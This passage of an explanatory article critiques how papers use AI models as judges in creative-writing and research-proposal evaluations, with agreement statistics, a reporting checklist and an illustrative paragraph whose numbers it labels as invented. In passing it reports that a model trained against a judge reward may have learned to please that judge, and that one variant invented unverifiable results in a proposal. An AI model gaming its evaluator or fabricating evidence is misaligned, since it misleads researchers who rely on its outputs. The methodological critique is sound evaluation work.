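| Craft | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Fit with the genre | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.08 to 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Characterisation | 0.05 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Originality | −0.08 | 0.19 | −0.01 to 0.38 | 0.04 |

The result for structure is convincing, although the volunteers often disagreed about individual stories. Their average ratings favoured the whole brief in 35 of the 50 pairs and the staged one in 10, with five ties. Without the ties, the whole brief won 78% of the pairs, with an interval from about 64% to 87%.

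On originality, the model judges slightly favoured the staged stories, while the volunteers leaned towards the others. The volunteers' interval just includes zero, so they may have had no preference. But sampling error would not easily explain the 0.27-point gap between the two groups. Singh and colleagues sensibly treat this gap as a reason to keep human and automatic scores separate.

The paper also describes a smaller study testing a model judge, in which the judge and one person separately compared the two stories in each of 30 other pairs. The kappa for this study counts near misses on a five-step preference scale as partial agreement.

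| Question | Same direction as the person | Kappa | Same direction after swapping the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which story follows the instructions better? | 63.3% | 0.544 | 76.7% |
| Which story is better written? | 40.0% | 0.078 | 83.3% |

The judge was at least as consistent about writing quality as about instruction following, but on quality it agreed with people hardly more than chance would predict. Consistency under reordering is therefore weak evidence that a judge's quality ratings match readers' preferences.

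Thirty pairs are too few to measure that agreement precisely. The 40% is 12 pairs out of 30, which gives an interval from about 25% to 58%. If the two agreement rates were independent, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 12.5 points, so even the 23-point difference could be due to chance. The low alphas in the larger study also suggest that a second reader might not have matched the first much better.

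It's unclear whether the separate scores are better. The judges' scores for structure had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the volunteers' average ratings, but that figure pools 100 stories by six models of very different ability. The paper doesn't report how well the differences between the judges' scores within each pair correlated with the differences between the volunteers' ratings.

The paper also doesn't report the judges' average difference on the 50 pairs that people rated. It compares the judges' average over 960 pairs with people's average over 50, which doesn't show how much the judges' average differs from people's on the same pairs. A corrected estimate would also need some reweighting, because the researchers chose 30 of the 50 pairs to balance models and genres.

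Among 180 pairs in which both stories met the same share of the requirements, the model judges still scored the whole-brief stories 0.24 points higher on structure. The human analysis doesn't test this more specific claim, so only the judges' scores support it. Singh and colleagues say that the comparison can't identify what causes the remaining gap. They also say that agreement among their raters was low and that the benchmark can't be used to certify literary quality.

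### Blog posts written with an AI co-author

*COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) tested a writing assistant that leads its user through planning, drafting and review instead of waiting for instructions. Fourteen graduate students each wrote two blog posts on different topics, one with CoWriter and one with an ordinary chat assistant built on the same model.

Most of the paper is about the writers' experience, for which it has direct evidence that no model judge could have supplied. Eleven of the 14 writers would choose CoWriter for their next writing task, and one would choose the baseline. Eleven would also be more comfortable publishing the CoWriter post under their own name, compared with one for the baseline post.

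The evidence on the posts themselves is weaker. The researchers paired every CoWriter post with every baseline post on the same topic, which gave 48 pairs. GPT-5.5, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compared all 48, and five people compared a sample of 30. For each pair, the models and people answered 19 questions, such as which post was more enjoyable to read. The questions covered four dimensions.

Readers favoured CoWriter most on linguistic fluency and interestingness, where the paper reports preference rates 43% and 30% higher than the baseline's. If these figures are percentage points and there were no ties, readers preferred CoWriter in about 72% and 65% of the pairs. The judges' verdicts showed similar trends.

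However, the pairs overlap. The 48 pairs contain only 28 posts, and each post appears in three or four pairs, so one unusually good post can win several times. Treating the 30 human-rated pairs as independent would give an interval of about 55% to 88% for fluency and 48% to 82% for interestingness, but the true uncertainty is larger. If the overlap reduced the information to that of 14 independent pairs, the fluency interval would also include 50%. Resampling writers instead of pairs would give an interval that better reflects this uncertainty.

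Three of the five readers had also written posts for the study. They never rated a pair containing their own work, but they had used both systems and may have recognised the style of each. The other two readers wrote no posts and compared all 30 pairs, so reporting their verdicts separately would show whether the writers' familiarity with the systems affected the result.

Amar and colleagues had both human and judge verdicts on the 30 pairs, but they compared only the overall trends. Counting agreements and disagreements pair by pair would show whether the judges picked the same posts as the readers and which system the judges favored when they differed. Each judge also saw each pair in only one order, with CoWriter first in half of the pairs, so the paper can't show how many verdicts depended on position.

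The abstract emphasises "human touch" qualities such as storytelling and personal experience. Questions about these qualities were among the five, out of 19, with the largest preferences for CoWriter. The largest of many noisy results usually shrink in a new sample, but the judges also favoured CoWriter on similar questions.

The researchers reasonably call their study exploratory, but they conclude that CoWriter significantly improves the final output as well as the writing process. They report significance tests for the writers' answers and the process measures, but no test or interval for the readers' judgments of the posts. A safer summary would be that the students preferred writing with CoWriter, and that readers in a small follow-up tended to prefer the posts written with it.

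### Research proposals and 60 human judgments

In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write more creative research proposals. During training, a model judge rewarded proposals for ideas that were new, feasible and relevant.

For the evaluation, GPT-5.1 reconstructed a plausible reference proposal for each of several hundred funded projects. GPT-5.1 then compared the new proposals with these references on originality, and SciJudge, a model trained to predict which of two papers will attract more citations, compared them on likely impact.

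| Proposals from | Win rate on originality | Win rate on impact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.2% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 56.3% | 29.9% |

In direct comparisons, the trained model beat the untrained one 97.6% of the time on originality and 82.5% on impact. These differences are too large to come from sampling error, but people might not see the same improvement.

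To check the judges, two experienced researchers compared a small set of proposals with their references. Both read 15 of the pairs, and they agreed with each other on 12 for impact and 13 for originality. The judges agreed with the researchers in 46 of 60 judgments on impact and 43 of 60 on originality.

The paper reports 72.4% for originality, but 43 out of 60 is 71.7%. The reported percentage matches 42 out of 58, so two judgments may be missing from that calculation. The discrepancy is small compared with the sampling error. The interval for 43 out of 60 runs from 59% to 81%, and the one for 46 out of 60 runs from 65% to 86%. Both intervals are slightly too narrow because some of the 60 judgments concern the same pair.

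The 72% agreement may also be less impressive than it sounds. The sample mixed proposals from the trained model, the untrained model and GPT-4.1. If each supplied a third of the pairs, the win rates above imply that GPT-5.1 chose the reference about 76% of the time. If the researchers chose it equally often, chance alone would produce 64% agreement, and kappa would be only about 0.2. The researchers' preferences may have been more balanced, which would raise kappa. Readers could calculate kappa if the four counts were reported for each generator.

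The paper also doesn't report how often the two researchers preferred the trained model's proposals, which matters more than how often they agreed with the judges. With about 11 such pairs, that win rate would have been very imprecise, but it would have been the only direct human evidence on the method.

The originality judge was not fully independent of the training either. That judge, GPT-5.1, comes from the same company as GPT-4.1, which served as a judge in the reward system. The description of the reward and the final judge's instructions both favour proposals that open "genuinely new technical directions", and both call for comparing ideas with retrieved papers. The model may therefore have learned what this kind of judge rates as original.

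Two other details support the method. The gain was also large when measured with SciJudge, which comes from a different group and did not supply the reward. GPT-5.1 wrote the references, so any bias it has towards its own text would have lowered the trained model's win rate.

Kargupta and colleagues also give an example of how an originality score can miss unverifiable evidence. One version of their model, which they also rewarded for its intermediate steps, had a higher originality win rate of 61.6%. But they found that its proposal for improving online lectures supported a distinctive idea with precise results that nobody could verify.

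The paper calls the human study small-scale and presents it as an additional check, but concludes that the results support using the judges as proxies for human judgment. That conclusion is too strong for 60 judgments with agreement somewhere between 59% and 86%. The evidence shows that two judges strongly preferred the trained model's proposals and agreed fairly often with two researchers, but not how often people prefer those proposals.

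### What most papers report

These three papers disclose more than many do. Anand found 628 preprints from 2024 to 2026 using five search queries fixed in advance, and sampled 320 of them. A model extracted details from 312 of those, of which 227 compared systems using a model judge. Anand's text says the percentages below are based on those 227 papers, but a table caption gives the number as 92.

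| What the paper states | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| The judge model | 91.2% |
| The number of prompts | 70.0% |
| Any measure of uncertainty, such as an interval or test | 45.8% |
| The exact version of the judge | 38.8% |
| Whether the evaluation was repeated | 19.8% |

A person then coded 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers. The person and the model disagreed about repetition on only one paper. They agreed less often about uncertainty, for which Anand gives a range of 46% to 67%. The figure for repetition is probably too high, since it includes papers that repeated calls only to change the order of the answers.

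Many of the reported gains are also small. Anand converted 60 of them to a scale from 0 to 5 and found a median of 0.28 points, with half of the gains between 0.13 and 0.63. With one judge and each benchmark's usual number of prompts, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, so the median gain is too small to detect on any of the four benchmarks. Even a true difference equal to the smallest detectable one would reach significance only about half the time.

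Most of the 60 gains come from tests whose thresholds nobody has measured. Between 60% and 73% of the gains fall below thresholds borrowed from two public benchmarks, and Anand treats that share as an upper bound. Those thresholds also come from the nine-judge panel and would be lower with current judges alone. The fairest comparison uses the 17 gains reported on MT-Bench, which had a median of 0.17 points and were all below MT-Bench's threshold of 0.54.

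A gain below the threshold can still be real. When Anand compared pairs of identical systems, the usual test gave a false positive only 2.5% of the time. The main problem is that these studies have too little statistical power to show whether the gain is real.

An interval understates the uncertainty in a result if it ignores differences between judges. In Anand's data, resampling only the prompts gave margins of 0.34 to 0.49 points, while thresholds that also allowed for differences between judges ran from 0.58 to 1.24. Kargupta and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own intervals, which cover only the uncertainty from sampling proposals.

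Anand also suggests that papers with better reporting make more reliable claims. Of the 35 papers that named both the judge and the number of prompts, 14 (40%) had gains above MT-Bench's threshold, compared with 6 of the other 25 (24%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

### A reporting checklist

Arawjo provides a checklist for studies that combine human and model judgments. The version below adapts it to a comparison between a method and a baseline.

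| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| Claim | The baseline, the main question, the rule for ties, and which decisions the researchers fixed before judging |
| Prompts | Their source, number and type, how the researchers selected them, and whether anyone used them to develop the method |
| Raters | Who they were, how the researchers recruited and paid them, how many pairs each person read, any exclusions, and how often raters agreed |
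| Judge set-ups | Every set-up tried, with its exact model version, settings, full instruction, answer order, number of runs and win rate |
| Independence | Whether any judge, or a related model, helped to train or tune the method, and which data the researchers used to tune the judge |
| Sampling | How the researchers chose the pairs for people to read, and any departure from a random draw |
| Agreement | All four counts for people against the main judge, with kappa, the squared correlation and the judge's lean |
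| Result | The human win rate, the judge's win rate and the combined estimate, each with an interval, plus the method of correction and the effective sample size |
| Other differences | Answer lengths, rates of serious errors, and results for important groups of prompts or readers |

Most of this fits in an appendix. If space is short, the four counts are the most useful to include. Publishing the individual verdicts is even better, because other researchers can then account for people who judged several pairs and for texts that appeared more than once.

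### A model paragraph

The running example left some details open, such as who the readers were. This paragraph fills them in with invented ones:

> We compared a model's answers with and without the method on 600 advice questions, drawn at random from a public collection. One hundred adults each read one randomly chosen pair of answers without knowing which system wrote which. They preferred the method in 58 of the 100 pairs (95% interval 48% to 67%). Our main judge compared all 600 pairs in both orders and preferred the method in 66% (62% to 70%). Its choice changed with the order on 60 pairs, and a third call settled those. A judge from another company preferred the method in 62% of pairs, and the method won 61% when the main judge scored each answer separately. On the 100 pairs that people read, the main judge agreed with them on 71 (kappa 0.39, squared correlation 0.155) but chose the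 method 9 points more often (interval −1 to 19). Combining the human and main-judge verdicts by prediction-powered inference with a tuned weight, we estimate that people prefer the method in 57.6% of comparisons (49% to 67%). This estimate is about as precise as one from 115 human verdicts alone. The method's answers were clearly longer in 70 of the 100 pairs. People preferred the method in 46 of those 70 and in 12 of the other 30. Our data do not establish that people prefer the method.

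An appendix would give the four counts, the judges' versions and the full instructions. The abstract could say that model judges preferred the method in 61% to 66% of comparisons, while a human study of 100 pairs was inconclusive. It should not say that "human and automatic evaluations both favour the method", because most readers would take that to mean that the human study had found a preference, even though both win rates are above 50%.
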